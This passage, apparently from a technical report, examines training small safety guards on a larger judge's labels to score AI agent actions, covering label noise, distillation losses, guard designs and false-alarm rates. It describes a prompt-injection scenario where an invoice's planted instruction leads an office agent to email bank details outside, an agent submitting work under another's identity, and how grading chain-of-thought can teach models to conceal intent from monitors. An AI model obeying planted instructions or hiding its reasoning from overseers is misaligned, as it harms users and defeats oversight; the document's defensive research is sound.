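$$\tilde{q} = r\,q + f\,(1-q).$$

With $q = 0.01$, $r = 0.9$ and $f = 0.01$, the judge labels 1.89% of actions unsafe, almost twice the true rate. Out of 10,000 actions, it correctly flags 90 and wrongly flags 99. More than half of the examples labeled unsafe in the guard's training data are therefore harmless, even though the judge labels 98.9% of actions correctly. A guard that copied this judge perfectly would have a mean bias of 0.0089.

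Some errors are random, and asking the judge again can expose them. *AURA-Eval* (2026) ran three judges three times each on records of agent behaviour, with the sampling temperature at zero to minimise randomness. When asked whether the action was safe, each judge gave the same answer all three times for 94.0% to 98.8% of the samples. Judges are less consistent when naming the step that caused a failure. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, the most consistent judge gave the same answer three times in 19 of 20 episodes, and the least consistent did so in only 5. The two GPT-6 judges were much more consistent than the older GPT-5.5 and o3.

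Voting reduces random errors. If three judges each make independent mistakes 6% of the time, the majority is wrong about 1% of the time. Asking one consistent judge three times helps much less, because it usually repeats its mistakes. Different judges can share mistakes too. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) compared four judges on whole agent episodes. The judges mostly agreed with one another at rates above 0.85, but agreed with a mechanical check for unsafe tool calls at rates of only 0.81 to 0.85. Shared mistakes could explain this gap, but the two methods may also measure slightly different things.

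StepGen has a similar limitation, since GLM-5.1 both labels the actions and scores the quality of the results. An unsafe action that it mislabels as safe can pass both stages. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the data may inherit annotation errors. They tested the finished guard on 100 episodes that people had checked, but those came from another dataset, so the test doesn't measure how many of StepGen's labels are wrong.

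Ambiguous rules cause another kind of error. In *MobileWorldSafety* (2026), a human expert reviewed 76 unclear runs by phone-operating agents and agreed with the judge on 70. Most of the six disagreements were about whether the agent had read the injected content before it stopped, and there was no systematic disagreement about whether it had begun a risky action. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) found a similar pattern when judging the quality of agents' work, with repeated scores steadier for tool selection than for plan quality. For text answers, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found judges less reliable on subjective criteria and on advice in regulated fields such as finance than on explicit harms such as violence. A rule like "the agent sends a file to an address that the user did not provide" should therefore give cleaner labels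 than "the agent handles data irresponsibly".

Large judges often agree well with people overall. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), doctoral students with safety expertise and Gemini-2.5-Pro judged the same 25 cases for each of two agents. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.72 and 0.82, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. However, overall agreement can be high even when there is a problem with the unsafe labels, which are scarce.

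In *ShellBench* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol judged agents doing everyday tasks, and human annotators judged a sample of the same cases without seeing its verdicts. They agreed with 89.9% of its verdicts overall, for a kappa of 0.75. On safety criteria, they confirmed 81 of the judge's 84 passes but only 10 of its 17 fails. Seventeen fails are too few for a precise estimate, and the criteria applied to whole tasks rather than single actions. If the same proportion held for step labels, about 41% of the actions labeled unsafe would be harmless, and the guard would learn to flag them.

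Wrong passes also matter, because passes are so common. If the judge passes 9,900 of 10,000 actions and 0.5% of those passes are wrong, it has labelled roughly 50 unsafe actions as safe. These errors are hard to notice because few people recheck actions the judge passed.

A judge can be too strict in one setting and too lenient in another. GPT-4o flagged most of the safe AgentDojo steps but missed 40% of the unsafe or borderline steps from Agent Security Bench. Raising its threshold to flag fewer safe steps would probably make it miss more unsafe ones. Human checks therefore need to cover each type of task separately and include random samples of both the steps the judge passed and the steps it flagged.

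### Whether the guard should read the agent's reasoning

In TS-Bench, the action under review includes the agent's "Thought", a short piece of reasoning that the agent writes before each tool call. TS-Guard therefore reads this reasoning, and so does Agarwal and colleagues' judge. The reasoning can be valuable evidence because, according to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), it may contain things that training discourages a model from showing in its outputs, such as an intent to misbehave.

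OpenAI's stated practice is to keep a model's step-by-step reasoning out of the scores. Its initial guidelines for reinforcement learning, published on 28 September 2026 in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, recommend that automated graders not be able to see this reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The general reason is that scoring the reasoning can teach a model to change what it writes there without changing what it does, which makes the reasoning less useful for monitoring.

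Developers can break this practice by accident. OpenAI disclosed that graders had accidentally read the reasoning in some of the training of its recent models, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, whose author mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the incident. The reasoning may also become weaker evidence for other reasons. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over what it writes in its reasoning, and predicts that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

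A guard whose score enters the policy update is an automated grader, so under OpenAI's guideline it would receive the agent's tool calls, tool outputs and messages, while the trainer would remove the reasoning from both the current action and the history. The judge should label the same reduced input. Otherwise, it might label a file search safe in one episode and unsafe in another because of the reasoning, and the guard would have to learn different labels for the same input.

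Removing the reasoning loses little for action fifteen, since the user's request, the planted instruction and the outside address remain. It loses more when an action is suspicious mainly because of its purpose, as with the search for the bank sheet. A separate monitor can still read the reasoning and alert people, as long as its output doesn't affect the reward.

Removing the reasoning may also keep the guard from learning a shortcut from StepGen's data. In the Aware branch, the agent briefly explains the risk before it continues safely, so a guard that reads the explanation could learn to score it instead of the action. TS-Guard's training examples include the agent's thoughts, so it would need retraining before anyone used it without them.

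## How the guard is built and trained on the judge's labels

Developers usually build a guard from a pretrained language model, such as an encoder with a few hundred million parameters or a chat model with a few billion. Training then moves the model's score for each action towards the judge's verdict.

### The distillation loss

For action $i$, let $p_i$ be the judge's probability that the action is unsafe, $g_i$ the guard's probability, and $y_i$ a label of 1 for unsafe or 0 for safe. The standard loss over $n$ actions is

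$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[(1-\alpha)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_i\,\|\,g_i) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(y_i,g_i)\Big].$$

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two probabilities,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,g) = p\ln\frac{p}{g} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-g},$$

which is zero when the guard matches the judge exactly. The second is the cross-entropy, which equals $-\ln g$ if the label is unsafe and $-\ln(1-g)$ if it is safe. The weight $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1.

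The probability $p_i$ is called a *soft label* and $y_i$ a *hard label*. Suppose the trainer runs the judge five times on the office agent's search for the bank-details sheet, and three of the outputs are "unsafe". The soft label is 0.6, and a majority vote gives a hard label of 1. If the guard currently scores the search at 0.3, the divergence is 0.19 and the cross-entropy is 1.20, so with $\alpha = 0.5$ the loss is 0.70. Training on the soft label alone would bring the guard's score to 0.6, while training on the hard label alone would keep raising it towards 1. With both terms, the loss is lowest at $(1-\alpha)p + \alpha y$, which is 0.8 here, so the mixture has the same effect as a single soft label of 0.8.

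A hard label supplied by people adds information that the judge didn't have, whereas one made by rounding the judge's probability only makes the guard more confident. If the judge would call each of a hundred actions unsafe 60% of the time, their soft labels add up to 60, but rounding turns them all into 1s, which add up to 100. Asking the judge once about each action gives about 60 "unsafe" labels, which are noisier than soft labels but have the right average. Rounding can also lower the total, since a hundred actions at 0.1 become a hundred 0s. Because the multiplier depends on the guard's average score, rounded labels can bias the multiplier even if the guard fits them perfectly.

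*Temperature* controls how soft the labels are. A model computes a raw score $z$, called a logit, and converts it into the probability $1/(1+e^{-z})$. Dividing $z$ by a temperature $T$ above 1 before the conversion moves the probability towards 0.5. At $T=2$, a judge's 0.95 becomes 0.81 and its 0.01 becomes 0.09. As $T$ approaches zero, they approach the hard labels 1 and 0. A higher temperature makes the differences between near-certain cases larger, so the guard can learn more from them.

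Trainers normally divide the guard's logits by the same temperature during training and stop doing so once training ends. Softening only the labels would teach the guard to score an ordinary safe action at 0.09 instead of 0.01. In the invented run, the 15,206 safe actions in one update would then add about 1,390 to the total penalty, compared with 154 from the truly unsafe actions.

### HarmAug and what followed

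*HarmAug* (Lee, Seong and colleagues, 2024) is an early example, though for chat moderation rather than agents. The teacher was Llama-Guard-3, a moderation model with 8 billion parameters, and the student was DeBERTa, an encoder with 435 million. The training data combined WildGuardMix, an existing set of labelled prompts and replies, with 100,000 harmful instructions written by a small language model. Each new instruction appeared three times, once with a refusal, once with a harmful reply and once alone. The teacher labelled each version as harmful if it gave a probability of harm above 0.5. Like StepGen's branches, the refusals and harmful replies show the student different responses to the same context.

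In *HarmAug*, the student's average F1 over four benchmarks was 0.736, against 0.708 for its teacher. The synthetic instructions explain only part of this lead, since a student trained without them reached 0.727. The students probably beat the teacher because they also learned from WildGuardMix's own labels. The first student scored higher than the teacher on WildGuardMix's test set (0.758 to 0.685) and on ToxicChat (0.628 to 0.486), but lower on the other two benchmarks. A guard trained only on its judge's labels has no second set of labels to learn from, so *HarmAug* gives little reason to expect it to beat the judge.

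The synthetic data had a larger effect on the ranking of scores, raising the average AUPRC (area under the precision–recall curve) from 0.796 to 0.836. AUPRC summarises the share of flags that are correct at each level of recall, so it is more informative than AUROC when unsafe cases are scarce.

Lee and colleagues also trained smaller versions of the student:

| Model | Parameters | Average F1 | Average AUPRC |
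|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 8 billion | 0.708 | 0.772 |
| Largest student | 435 million | 0.736 | 0.836 |
| Base student | 184 million | 0.709 | 0.809 |
| Small student | 142 million | 0.678 | 0.795 |
| Smallest student | 71 million | 0.644 | 0.759 |

The largest student needed only 0.6% of the teacher's arithmetic, but it took 25% of the teacher's time per token and cost 26% as much to run. Estimates of GPU time based on arithmetic alone, like the earlier ones for the invented run, may therefore be too low for very small guards.

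Lee and colleagues tried several temperatures for the teacher's labels and found that hard labels gave the best AUPRC. AUPRC depends only on the order of the scores, so this result doesn't show which labels give the right average.

Guo, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Distilled Retrieval-Augmented Guarding Model for Online Malicious Intent Detection*, got their best results with a weight of 0.6 on the divergence and 0.4 on the cross-entropy, and putting more weight on the divergence also made training more stable. Their system, ADRAG, detects malicious user prompts. They distilled a 395-million-parameter encoder into one with 149 million parameters, which averaged an F1 of 0.821 against the teacher's 0.831. A model of the same size trained without a teacher reached only 0.792, even though they tried 600 hyperparameter settings for it and only 100 for the distilled one. Distillation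 closed about three quarters of the gap. This is the most direct evidence that training on a teacher's probabilities can work better than training on the dataset's labels alone, though the teacher was itself a small encoder.

ADRAG trains the teacher alone in the first phase, both models together in the second, and the student with the teacher frozen in the third. Only the third phase applies when the judge is hosted, because the trainer can't update the judge's weights.

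ADRAG also retrieves similar labelled examples from a database and puts them in the guard's input. A trainer could use this to give a guard newly labelled actions without retraining it. But an email that sends the bank sheet to the company's auditor looks almost the same as one that sends it to a stranger, so the most similar example may have the opposite label. Guo and colleagues found this problem in Dynahate, a hate-speech dataset where 71% of the query–example pairs had mismatched labels. Training with retrieved examples lowered F1 there from 0.528 to 0.471, but adding misleading examples during training raised it to 0.516.

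### Encoder, decoder or probe

A guard can score every possible label in a single pass. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) does this with a 300-million-parameter encoder. The encoder takes the text and the names of the labels as input, and a small classifier scores each label from the encoder's internal state at that label's position. On replies from chat models, GLiGuard's average F1 was 82.7, compared with 84.1 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard.

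GLiGuard did worse on XSTest, which includes safe requests that resemble harmful ones. It scored 74.3, while Qwen3Guard scored 92.1. This weakness would matter more for agents, since few of their actions are unsafe.

GLiGuard's speed advantage also shrinks as inputs get longer. It was about 16 times as fast as Qwen3Guard on 64 tokens (26 versus 426 milliseconds), but less than seven times as fast on 1,024 tokens (73 versus 486 milliseconds). The office agent's history grows to 15,000 tokens, and an encoder can't use caching to avoid rereading it. *GLiNER Guard* (2026), which presents another encoder guard, acknowledges that larger decoders are still better at judging replies and at handling cases that need reasoning over longer contexts.

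A decoder can write its verdict as text, usually with a risk category. Alternatively, the trainer can compare the logits of the two possible answers, before the model writes anything:

$$g = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}+e^{z_{\text{safe}}}}.$$

This gives a graded score and avoids nearly all text generation, which can be slow. In Zaratiana and colleagues' timings, the 27-billion-parameter ShieldGemma took only 85 milliseconds on a 64-token input because it outputs a single yes-or-no token. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, which writes a structured answer, took 421 milliseconds. A trainer can also replace the text output with a new classification layer. Guo and colleagues found only modest differences between the two approaches, and which one did better depended on the model.

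A *linear probe* is simpler still. The trainer freezes a language model, takes its internal activations $h$ at the end of an action, and trains only the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ in

$$g = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}.$$

Xie and colleagues' judge of answer quality works this way. A probe has only a few thousand numbers to train, so the trainer can refit it quickly whenever new labels arrive. But a probe can use only what the frozen model already represents. If the model's activations don't reflect whether the recipient appeared in the user's request, the probe can't separate the two emails. The trainer could instead attach a probe to the policy itself, which has already computed its activations, but every policy update changes them.

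| Form | Source of the score | Processing for each new action | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder classifier | Internal state of the whole input | The whole history again | Long histories |
| Decoder with a written verdict | Generated text | New tokens, then text generation | Slow, and may return only a flag |
| Decoder with a probability readout | Logits of the possible answers | New tokens only, with caching | Scores may have the wrong average |
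| Linear probe on a decoder | Weighted sum of activations | New tokens only, with caching | Limited to what the frozen model represents |

For agents with long histories, the last two forms look the most practical, but they may need a larger model. When Lee and colleagues distilled their teacher into a 494-million-parameter decoder, its AUPRC was 0.706, well below the 0.836 of the slightly smaller encoder. Guo and colleagues' 395-million-parameter encoder also beat a 2.8-billion-parameter decoder. Both comparisons used chat text and older decoders, so they don't show how large the difference would be on agent histories.

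### Reasoning before the verdict

Some guards write out their reasoning before they decide, which takes the most computation of any form of written verdict. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, tested whether this improves accuracy. Na trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter decoder in two ways on a public set of 127,465 chat-moderation examples, each with a verdict and written reasoning. One version learned to write the reasoning and then the verdict, and the other learned to write only the verdict. Their F1 scores were almost identical, at 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. Na also trained LeanGuard, a 395-million-parameter encoder, on the verdicts alone. It reached 82.90 with roughly a hundredth of the computation of a reasoning guard.

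Na argues that the reasoning guard mostly reaches its verdict first and justifies it afterwards. When Na generated the reasoning several times, the majority verdict differed from the original on only 5% of inputs. This is weak evidence, because sound reasoning would also reach the same verdict each time. A probe of the guard's activations gives stronger support. The probe's confidence that the input was harmful was about 0.67 both near the start of the reasoning and at the verdict, so the later reasoning seems to have changed little.

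Reasoning can also make a guard's scores harder to use. At a false-positive rate of 1%, LeanGuard had a recall of 44.8% and the reasoning guard only 10.1%. Once a model has written its conclusion, it assigns nearly all the probability to one verdict, so its scores cluster near 0 and 1. In the invented run, a 1% false-positive rate means about 152 false flags per update. At those recall rates, a guard like LeanGuard would catch 69 of the 154 unsafe actions, and the reasoning guard 16.

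LeanGuard also tolerated label errors well. When Na randomly changed 30% of its training labels, F1 fell by only 2.5 points. But a judge's errors are less random. If the judge wrongly flags every email that mentions bank details, the guard can learn to do the same.

The main uncertainty is whether these results apply to agents. The test examples were mostly short or had the decisive content near the start, and a 512-token input window was enough to match the reasoning guard. Na expects reasoning to be more useful when a decision involves several steps, rules that combine conditions, or information from tools. Judging action fifteen is closer to this, since the guard must connect the email with a request made fourteen actions earlier and with an instruction in a supplier's invoice.

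### Learning from explanations without writing them

A guard can train on written explanations and still give only a verdict when used. *DT-Guard* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter decoder this way for chat moderation. GLM-5.1 annotated the training examples with reasoning, an intent, a risk category and a safety label. In every test, the guard produced only the intent, risk category and safety label.

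| Training examples that included reasoning | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.856 |
| All | 0.828 |
| A random half | 0.840 |
| All borderline cases and half of the rest | 0.860 |

Including reasoning in every example made the guard worse, because it learned to give a verdict after a page of reasoning that was missing at test time. Mixing examples with and without reasoning gives the guard practice at answering directly, while the explanations still adjust the weights it uses for those answers. But the best mixture was only 0.004 better than using no reasoning.

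Liu and colleagues gained more by focusing on difficult examples. They had the guard answer each training example three times and skipped those it got right every time. If it failed all three times, they trained it on the correct answer with reasoning, which raised F1 to 0.864. If its answers were mixed, they used direct preference optimisation, which trained the guard to favour its own correct answers over its incorrect ones. This raised F1 to 0.878. Because those answers included reasoning, it's unclear how much of the gain came from the reasoning and how much from the choice of examples.

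*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) takes this idea further. During training, its guard learns from a teacher that writes explicit reasoning. In use, the guard processes extra tokens that stand in for the stages of reasoning, all in a single pass, and then writes a short decision. If someone asks for an explanation, a separate set of added weights reconstructs one from the stored internal states. This happens after the decision and can't change it. The design would suit a training run in which people review a few flagged actions, because only those actions would need explanations. A fluent explanation still doesn't prove that the guard made its decision for the stated reason.

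### StepGuard's two training stages

Unlike these chat guards, StepGuard judges agent actions. Zheng and colleagues first trained the chat model Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 3,000 StepGen examples by supervised learning, which raises the probability of each token in a target answer. Every target labels the example safe or unsafe and names its risk category. If the label is unsafe, the target also points to the step at fault and gives a reason.

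After this stage, the guard was correct on 91.1% of unsafe examples but only 69.3% of safe ones. To reduce this gap of 21.8 percentage points, the second stage uses GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, to train the guard rather than the agent. The guard writes several answers for each example. An answer earns 0.5 for the right safety label and another 0.5 if the risk category is also right. Ordinary GRPO then computes an advantage $A_{ij}$ for answer $j$ to example $i$.

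Zheng and colleagues' variant, Balance-GRPO, multiplies that advantage by two weights:

$$A'_{ij} = c_i\,\omega_i\,A_{ij}.$$

The weight $c_i$ corrects for unequal numbers of safe and unsafe examples. In a batch of $B$ examples, of which $n_k$ have the same label as example $i$, it equals $B/(2n_k)$, limited to a fixed range. The weight $\omega_i$ depends on which kind of example the guard is getting wrong more often. Let $\Delta$ be its accuracy on safe examples minus its accuracy on unsafe ones, measured relative to a target gap. The method ignores small values of $\Delta$ and caps large ones. Then

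$$\omega_i = \begin{cases} 1+\kappa\max(-\Delta,0) & \text{if example } i \text{ is safe,}\\ 1+\kappa\max(\Delta,0) & \text{if example } i \text{ is unsafe,}\end{cases}$$

where $\kappa$ sets the strength of the correction. For example, suppose a batch has equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples, the target gap is zero, and the guard is right on 70% of the safe ones and 90% of the unsafe ones. Then $\Delta = -0.2$. With $\kappa = 2$, safe examples get a weight of 1.4 and unsafe ones keep a weight of 1. As the gap closes, the weights return to normal.

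Zheng and colleagues compared this with simpler ways to balance the guard:

| Training method | Accuracy on safe examples | Accuracy on unsafe examples | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised stage only | 69.3% | 91.1% | 21.8 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 75.3% | 88.3% | 13.0 |
| More safe examples | 84.5% | 76.2% | 8.3 |
| GRPO with fixed weights | 85.4% | 77.5% | 7.9 |
| Balance-GRPO | 78.4% | 86.4% | 8.0 |

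Balance-GRPO had the highest overall accuracy, at 82.2%, but beat fixed weights by only 0.4 points. The difference was larger when the guards checked running agents' actions. Compared with ordinary GRPO, Balance-GRPO raised the agents' task performance by 5.4 points on AgentDojo, to 90.7%. On AgentDyn, a second set of agent tasks with prompt injections, it raised performance by 6.7 points, to 66.7%. The attack success rate was only 0.3 points higher on each.

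A small gap may be the wrong goal for a guard that supplies training costs. If 1% of actions are unsafe, even a small drop in accuracy on safe actions adds many false flags. At the rates in the table, the Balance-GRPO guard would wrongly flag about 3,280 actions per update in the invented run and catch 133 unsafe ones, while the guard with fixed weights would wrongly flag about 2,220 and catch 119. Ordinary actions are probably easier to judge than these test examples, so there should be fewer false flags in practice, but the trade-off would remain. A trainer can set the target gap above zero to make the method favour accuracy on safe examples.

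### What distillation adds to an untrained scorer

The trainer could also skip training the guard and instead put the safety rules in the prompt of an off-the-shelf chat model. The probability readout formula then turns the model's logits into a score. This approach needs the judge's labels only to check the results.

Zheng and colleagues tested StepGuard's starting model before training, but they measured its verdicts and not its probabilities. On the AgentDojo steps, training raised accuracy from 86.6% to 95.7% and F1 from 72.6 to 93.0. On the AgentHarm steps, accuracy rose only from 72.1% to 73.8%, while F1 rose from 65.9 to 75.2. In a separate test of verdict stability, the untrained model passed 98.9% of safe cases but caught only 22.2% of unsafe ones.

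Training a guard to diagnose whole episodes can make it worse at judging single actions. AgentDoG, a guard built on a model of the same family and size, was trained this way. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, it improved at diagnosing episodes, but its average accuracy on single steps was 52.5%, compared with 79.3% for the untrained model. Labels on single actions therefore seem to matter at least as much as the distillation method.

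Han's scorer, which also uses an open model without further training, shows a different limit of that approach. It ranked responses well, but its average score could be far too high. The trainer may be able to correct the average with a small labelled sample, without retraining the model. Training on the judge's labels can fix actions ranked in the wrong order, which rescaling the scores can't do.

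The hosted model JEV needs no training by the user either. Its design is undisclosed, so a trainer can't check whether its training data overlapped with a benchmark or whether it already learned from a larger judge. A hosted model can also change between training runs, which would change the meaning of a budget based on its scores. The trainer can avoid this by keeping an exact copy of a guard with open weights.

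Comparing these options costs little relative to a full training run. At the price measured for GPT-6 on short items, labelling 1% of the actions in the invented run would cost about $940. The trainer could distil a guard on most of those labels and use the rest to compare it with an untrained readout and with JEV. If a cheap scorer ranks the actions as well as the guard does, and a simple correction fixes its average score, the trainer doesn't need a distilled guard.

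## What accuracy is lost, and whether the trained policy suffers

A trainer can compare the guard's verdicts with the judge's, which measures agreement, or with labels from another source, which measures correctness. Suppose the judge is right about 90% of actions and the guard agrees with it on 95%. The guard's accuracy could be as low as 85%, if the judge is right every time they disagree, or as high as 95%, above the judge's own, if the judge is wrong every time they disagree.

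A guard can be more accurate than its judge when the judge's errors are random, because random errors, unlike consistent ones, partly cancel out over many labels. A guard can also surpass its judge by learning from labels that did not come from the judge, as the HarmAug student probably did.

Xie and colleagues compared their small judges of answer quality with GPT-4o. On their general-domain test set, the 1.7-billion-parameter probe matched 87.5% of GPT-4o's verdicts, weighted by the importance of each criterion. A human annotator matched 90.9% on a sample from the same set. These two figures would allow the probe to agree with the human on anywhere from 78% to 97% of verdicts, so a trainer who wants to know whether the guard is right has to check it directly against people or constructed labels.

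### StepGuard against larger models

Zheng and colleagues compared StepGuard with larger models on the AgentDojo and AgentHarm parts of TS-Bench. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Model | Parameters | AgentDojo steps | AgentHarm steps | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 397 billion | 91.3 | 77.5 | 84.4 |
| StepGuard | 4 billion | 93.0 | 75.2 | 84.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | Undisclosed | 90.3 | 76.4 | 83.3 |
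| TS-Guard | 7 billion | 83.5 | 76.4 | 79.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, StepGuard's starting model | 4 billion | 72.6 | 65.9 | 69.2 |
| AgentDoG | 4 billion | 55.6 | 66.6 | 61.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 26.1 | 82.3 | 54.2 |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | 0.0 | 77.3 | 38.6 |

StepGuard scores within a point of both large models. It could score higher than GPT-5.4 because it learned its verdicts from labels that StepGen assigned. GPT-5.4 only wrote explanations for those labels afterward.

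Models with similar F1 scores can make very different errors. The published accuracy and F1 on the AgentHarm steps imply that GPT-5.4 flagged essentially all 210 unsafe steps but also about 130 of the 206 safe ones, while StepGuard flagged about 165 unsafe steps and 64 safe ones. If their scores were used to penalize actions during training on tasks like these, GPT-5.4 would penalize most harmless actions, and StepGuard would miss about a fifth of the unsafe ones.

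The chat-moderation guards do well on the AgentHarm steps, where the user's own request is often harmful, but fail on the AgentDojo steps, where the request is harmless and the attack arrives in a tool's output. Qwen3Guard's F1 of zero means it flagged none of the unsafe steps.

AgentDoG, a guard trained on whole episodes, averaged an F1 of 77.8 on three whole-episode benchmarks, compared with 63.3 for its starting model. It scored lower than that model when judging individual steps. In the separate test of verdict stability, it caught 98.8% of unsafe cases but passed only 26.5% of safe ones. Such a guard might be useful for reviewing finished episodes, but its per-step scores would penalize most of a harmless agent's actions.

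### What two step-level benchmarks can show

These two test sets are good enough to reveal large failures, such as Qwen3Guard's, and to show that a 4-billion-parameter model can match much larger ones on familiar kinds of attack. They aren't precise enough to rank models that differ by a point or less. With only 416 AgentHarm steps, StepGuard's accuracy there has a standard error of about 2 points, and more if the guard tends to get steps from the same episode right or wrong together. Zheng and colleagues ran each test three times on the same trained model, and StepGuard's scores varied by less than 0.6 points. Retraining the guard could change its scores by more.

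The sets are also too small to measure the low false-positive rates that training requires. On the 868 safe AgentDojo steps, a guard with a 0.5% false-positive rate would flag about four and a guard with a 1% rate about nine, a difference that chance could easily produce or erase. Measuring a rate of 0.5% to within a tenth of its value would take roughly 20,000 safe actions.

F1 also falls when unsafe actions are rarer. StepGuard's figures on the AgentDojo steps imply a recall of about 99% and a false-positive rate of nearly 6%. At those rates, its F1 would drop from 93 to about 26 in the invented run.

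Zheng and colleagues tested guards against human labels on 100 complete episodes from another agent system. StepGuard was right about 82 of them, catching 88% of the unsafe episodes and wrongly flagging 24% of the safe ones. TS-Guard was right about only 56, even though its accuracy on the AgentDojo steps was 91.7%. It was trained to judge single steps, which may explain much of the drop. The published comparison leaves out GPT-5.4 and other large judges, so it doesn't show how much accuracy a small guard loses relative to a large judge on human labels.

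### How false alarms build up over an episode

A false-positive rate that looks low for one action can still affect most episodes. If a guard flags a share $f$ of safe actions, and each flag is independent of the others, a harmless episode with $T$ actions gets at least one flag with probability

$$1-(1-f)^T.$$

| False-positive rate | Harmless 4-action episodes flagged | Harmless 30-action episodes flagged | False flags per 30-action episode |
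|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.5% | 78.5% | 1.5 |
| 1% | 3.9% | 26.0% | 0.3 |
| 0.5% | 2.0% | 14.0% | 0.15 |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 0.03 |

To keep at least 95% of harmless 30-action episodes free of flags, the guard would need a false-positive rate below about 0.17%. If training adds up the flags as costs, false alarms alone use up a budget of 0.15 at a rate of 0.5%.

The independence assumption is doubtful because the actions in an episode share a history. Once the office agent has opened the supplier's invoice, the planted instruction stays in the guard's input for every later action. A guard that reacts to the instruction itself may flag all of those actions, including the harmless ones. Mou and colleagues found that several models flagged harmless tool calls when the history contained an injection. ShieldAgent, for example, caught 97% of the unsafe AgentDojo steps, but its accuracy implies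 that it also flagged more than half of the safe ones.

Clustered false flags affect fewer episodes but penalize each one more. In the extreme case, a 5% false-positive rate could mean that the guard flags every action in 5% of harmless episodes and nothing in the rest. The average is still 1.5 false flags per episode, so the total penalty is the same, but it falls entirely on a few tasks. If those tasks require sending files, the policy may learn to avoid the mail tool.

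Shared history also makes the guard less likely to catch an attack that takes several steps. In the bank-sheet leak, a guard that doesn't recognise the instruction as an attack will probably miss the search, the opening of the file and the email. If its errors were independent, a guard with 89% recall on each step would miss all three only about once in 750 attacks.

The effect of a false flag also depends on what the training code does with it. If an episode ends at the first flag, a 5% false-positive rate stops the agent after an average of about 20 harmless actions in a long task. Mou and colleagues tested TS-Guard with a GPT-4o agent on AgentDojo, comparing ending the run at a flag with giving the agent feedback and letting it continue. The agent completed 20.8% of users' tasks when flags ended the run and 42.8% when it received feedback. Attacks succeeded about 1% of the time in both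 cases. False alarms explain only part of the gap, since stopping at a real attack also abandons the user's task, and the version that ended runs had an extra input filter.

Zheng and colleagues recorded an average of only 4.22 guard calls per AgentDojo task, so false alarms had little chance to build up. StepGuard didn't lower task performance on that benchmark (90.7% with the guard and 89.7% without). On AgentDyn, which has longer workflows, performance fell from 73.3% to 66.7%. On AgentHarm, StepGuard lowered the score for harmful behaviour from 22.8 to 3.4, but it also lowered completion of harmless tasks from 70.9% to 52.8%. The drop in harmless tasks completed is consistent with StepGuard's much higher false-positive rate on AgentHarm steps. In these tests, the guard blocked flagged actions and the agent could try something else, so the results don't show how training on the same false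 flags would change a policy.

### Where small guards lose accuracy

Zheng and colleagues went through StepGuard's 575 errors on the step and episode benchmarks and assigned a main cause to each. There were 268 missed unsafe cases:

| Main cause | Share of missed cases |
|---|---|
| Missed malicious intent | 19.8% |
| Misunderstood tool or malicious tool use | 17.5% |
| Authorisation or privacy violation | 17.5% |
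| Risk that develops over several steps | 17.5% |
| Injection that depends on context | 16.4% |
| Harmful misinformation or other content | 6.7% |
| Other | 4.5% |

Several of these causes require the guard to connect facts from different steps, as it must for action fifteen.

Rule exceptions cause both false positives and false negatives. Many of StepGuard's false positives were legitimate uses of sensitive tools, but it also wrongly flagged 64 cases of inefficient planning, irrelevant content and similar faults in the agent's work. In training, those flags would push the policy to work more neatly without making it safer. False negatives occur when the guard recognises an ordinary tool call but misses the limit on what the user authorised.

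A guard can easily miss unusual hazards because it was trained on few examples of them. Zheng and colleagues describe an agent that submitted work under another person's identity. StepGuard labelled the episode safe because it detected no prompt injection, data leak or system damage. A larger judge might detect the problem using general knowledge, but a guard trained mainly on injections is less likely to.

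*To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) compared 14 models that return a probability without writing text, including JEV, with four judge configurations that write out their verdicts. The tests were mostly on text answers. Five of the 14 models performed about as well as GPT-5.6 without reasoning at comparing answers. JEV's probabilities had the smallest calibration error of any judge tested (0.019, against 0.038 to 0.087 for the judges that write verdicts).

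The cheap scorers fell behind when they had to work out which answer was correct. On JudgeBench, the best of them picked the better answer 84.6% of the time, compared with 93.1% for GPT-5.6 with reasoning and 94.7% for Claude Opus 5.5. Giving the cheap scorers a short reference answer closed most of the gap, and 11 of the 14 then scored between 90.3% and 93.4%.

A similar approach might help with agents. For each task, the judge could write down what the user has authorised, such as reading the June invoices and sending one total to the accountant, and the guard could check every action against that note. Even if every task were new, the invented run would need only 32,000 notes, costing about $390 at GPT-6's price for short items. Nobody appears to have tested this for step-level safety, and the note wouldn't cover tasks whose proper scope becomes clear only as the agent works.

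Cheap scorers are also weak on long inputs, where even the strongest trailed GPT-5.6 by 10 to 12 points. This matters for a guard that has to read up to 15,000 tokens of history. Average accuracy over an episode could hide the loss because early actions have short histories, so a trainer should report the guard's recall and false-positive rate separately for early and late actions.

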